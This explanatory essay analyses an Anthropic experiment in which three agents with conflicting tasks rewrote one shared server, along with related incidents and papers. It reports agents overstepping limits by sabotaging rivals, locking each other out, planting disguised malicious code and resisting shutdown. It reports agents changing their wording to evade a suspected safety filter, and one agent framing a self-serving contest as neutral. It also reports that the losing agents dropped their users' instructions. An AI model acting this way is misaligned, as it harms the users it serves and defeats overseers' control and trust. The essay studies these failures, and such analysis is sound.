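### Three agents and one server

Each run used three copies of one model in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for coding agents, each working from a separate virtual machine. A fourth machine held the program they had to change, an application's server code written in Python. One agent was told to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

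Conflict could start without any agent meaning harm. Suppose the Go agent deploys its finished version, replacing the Rust agent's. The Rust agent can see only that its work has vanished, so it restores its own version, which removes the Go agent's work in turn.

Every model that Anthropic tested quickly treated interference from other agents as deliberate, and responded by protecting its own work and sabotaging theirs. The agents shut down one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised malicious code as a rival's. The attacks grew more aggressive as each side retaliated, and some used code that could copy itself. Each agent's view of the others resembles the one-sided vision that Pruitt describes in human quarrels.

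Some of the sabotage also ran automatically, so the fight could continue after an agent had turned to other work, without anyone deciding on another hostile move. An agent that wanted peace had to remove whatever it had left running, which is harder than just no longer insulting someone.

### An accidental fight over shared resources

Anthropic says that behaviour in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't identify the case. A likely candidate appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a report on the models' testing published two months earlier.

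In that incident, Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down. Some didn't realise that other copies of the same model were stopping them. They blamed a safety filter triggered by certain words in their reasoning, so they decided to use different words.

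These agents' tasks were compatible, since one agent could solve its problems without preventing another from solving its own. Such a fight can therefore happen without incompatible instructions. But shutting down some agents would have given each remaining agent a larger share of the request limit, so an agent could benefit from shutting down the others even if it hadn't judged them to be hostile.

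Anthropic found only one incident of this kind, and such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. But many of those outputs presumably came from agents that did not share a workspace, so the rate among agents that do could be much higher.

### Retaliation or removing an obstacle

The agents may have been trying to complete their tasks rather than retaliating. An agent told to get a Rust version running has a reason to disable anything that keeps replacing that version, whether it is a hostile agent or a badly configured timer. Some of the reasoning Anthropic published reads more like problem-solving than revenge. For example, one agent running on Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, considered locking out the other two because an endless fight would leave the server unusable.

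Researchers could separate these explanations with two comparisons that Anthropic doesn't report. They could replace two of the agents with a scheduled program that restores the Python version every ten minutes. If the remaining agent attacked the program just as hard, its sabotage wouldn't depend on seeing a hostile rival. They could also tell all three agents at the start that their colleagues had conflicting instructions. If that reduced the sabotage, misreading the interference must have been part of the cause.

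The paper does report that agents sometimes stopped fighting after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. This fits the idea that the agents fight because they misread each other, but causation could also run the other way, since an agent that has stopped fighting has more opportunity to work out what the others were trying to do.

### How the fights ended

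Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. The last column is an inference from the definitions.

| Outcome | What happened | Which users could get their chosen language |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked out the others | The winning agent's user |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | The remaining agent's user |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | Depends on the agreement |
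| Not settled | The agents had reached none of these after four hours | None reliably |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More time might have helped some of these, since dozens were still unresolved at the four-hour limit. But most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, so a slight difference in speed doesn't explain the gap.

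The difference is too large to be chance, but it may exaggerate how much individual agents differ in willingness to agree to a truce, because a single refusal prevents one. If each of three agents independently agreed 80% of the time, only 51% of runs would end in a truce, compared with 97% if each agreed 99% of the time. Real agents influence one another, so these numbers only illustrate how a moderate difference between agents can become a large one between groups.

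Agents also sometimes used force before agreeing to a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. That agent had already won, so it gave up an advantage by letting its rivals back in. This should make its offer of peace more credible than words alone, as compensation did for some models in the tests of apologies. The sacrifice was limited, though, because the agent could probably lock them out again.

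In many of the successful runs, agents left apologies in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

### A contest that favoured Rust

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to hold a tournament to see which programming language's version performed best, and the winning version became the codebase.

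One Rust agent proposed that all parties agree on an "objective, verifiable criterion". In its private reasoning, it expected Rust to win and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also warned itself against appearing to choose a measure because it was favourable. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

Choosing speed as the criterion strongly favoured Rust, because Rust programs usually run faster than comparable TypeScript programs. The test still looked neutral because anyone could check the results. A test of how easily the users' own programmers could maintain the new version might have favoured another language.

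Negotiators often propose a fair standard that they expect to favour them, and the other side can object or suggest a different one. The losing agents ran on the same model as the Rust agent, so they presumably also knew that Rust is fast. It is harder to explain why they accepted the standard. They may have put ending the fight ahead of finishing their tasks, or treated a measurable result as a good enough reason to drop them.

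### What a truce is worth to the users

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the agents' agreement dropped two of the three users' requests. The result would have been the same if the Rust agent had locked out the other two agents, since only one user would have got the requested language. By that count the contest is no better than force, although it does stop the damage.

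Suppose the TypeScript user's company has ten programmers who know TypeScript and none who know Rust. A faster Rust backend could be worse for that company than the old Python one, because nobody there could repair it. A speed test can't reveal this, and an agent that concedes after losing the test has made a decision its user should have made.

Any single choice of language would have disappointed two users, so the agents can't be blamed for failing to satisfy everyone. They could still have called a truce, stopped work, restored the Python version and asked the users to decide. No user would have had a finished migration that day, but all three options would have stayed open. The agents could also have run the contest first and reported the results, as long as they waited for the users' decision before replacing anything.

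Anthropic doesn't say how many truces took each form. The 98% measures how often the agents reached a truce, which may differ a lot from how often they served their users well. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game also agreed easily, at their customers' expense.

### Anthropic's two suggested causes

Anthropic suspects that successful coordination depends partly on whether a model considers what other agents are thinking and foresees how they will react. It blames the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. The other suggested cause is poor judgement about when to act autonomously. Developers want agents to work unsupervised but to stop and defer to a human when instructions conflict or are unclear.

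Predicting another agent's reactions doesn't necessarily lead to peace. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust version as the TypeScript agent's work so that the TypeScript agent's defences would leave it alone. It had to predict how those defences would respond, but it didn't have to consider why the other agent was installing TypeScript, which would have revealed the conflicting instructions. The Rust agent in the contest likewise anticipated how its proposal would look to the others, and used this to get an agreement that favoured Rust.

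The evidence for poor judgement seems stronger. The Mythos Preview agent that considered a lockout called it "very aggressive" and potentially harmful to real colleagues. Yet its published reasoning compared a lockout only with an endless fight, although it could also have stopped and asked a human.

Tests in other settings support this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8. In some of these cases, measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that it was overstepping. Teaching the model to recognise harmful actions would therefore not be enough to prevent them.

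### Whether more capable models show more restraint

Anthropic concludes that a model's ability to cooperate is separate from its other capabilities. As evidence, it notes that the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace, and that more capable models can use force more quickly.

The outcomes by model seem to contradict Anthropic's claim. Mythos 5, which Anthropic described at its release as the most capable model it had ever trained, reached a truce almost every time, while two much weaker models seldom did. The claim fits the models' behavior during the runs better, but even there, a few models from one company can't show that capability and restraint are unrelated. They also can't show that capability produces restraint, because newer models differ in their training as well. The results do support the weaker claim that a more capable model may still use force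 first.

In another experiment in the same report, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game together over 12 hours. Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively, but many conflicted and few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Some of the newer models' apparent cooperation may therefore come from avoiding one another's files, which isn't possible when three agents have to replace the same backend.

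### Preventing the fight

Security practitioners mostly recommend limiting what agents can do. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026), security researcher Jeremiah Fowler says that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. He recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, having humans approve sensitive actions, and keeping logs. Seemant Sehgal, head of the security company BreachLock, calls conflict a foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act on them.

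The agents had administrator rights on the shared server, so tighter permissions would prevent many lockouts. But the agents could still displace each other's versions, because each needs permission to install its own.

A coordinator could prevent the conflict by choosing one language before work starts. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that this works only if the coordinator has real control over the other agents. In some of the game-building groups, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. However, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. Blocking a group order until the agents had read their messages also helped.

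Paliskara and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Alibaba as well as Anthropic on everyday tasks in four simulated settings. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests. This is much milder than sabotage, but it shows that agents can fail one another's users even when nobody gives them directly contradictory tasks.

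Nobody knows how often a conflict like the one over the backend would occur in practice. Anthropic deliberately combined contradictory tasks with administrator rights, and *The Agents Called a Truce* describes the resulting setup as closer to a stress test than to normal use.

Training may also make such conflicts more or less likely. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson worries that agents trained to pursue goals too eagerly could turn small mistakes into conflict, even in settings meant to be cooperative. He points to a simulation of competing businesses in which Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds after Anthropic had trained it to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without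 either.

Making agents more willing to yield also creates risks. Anderson describes an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were also attacking. He asks how readily an agent will abandon its own task for one that a group assigns. The agents that lost the language contest gave up their tasks, although the group's decision in that case was peaceful.

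All three agents in each run of Anthropic's experiment were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an agent that yields met one that doesn't. To test this, researchers could put one Opus 4.6 agent on the server with two Mythos 5 agents. If the Mythos agents stood down and the Opus agent carried on, the run would count as passivity, and the user with the least restrained agent would get the backend.
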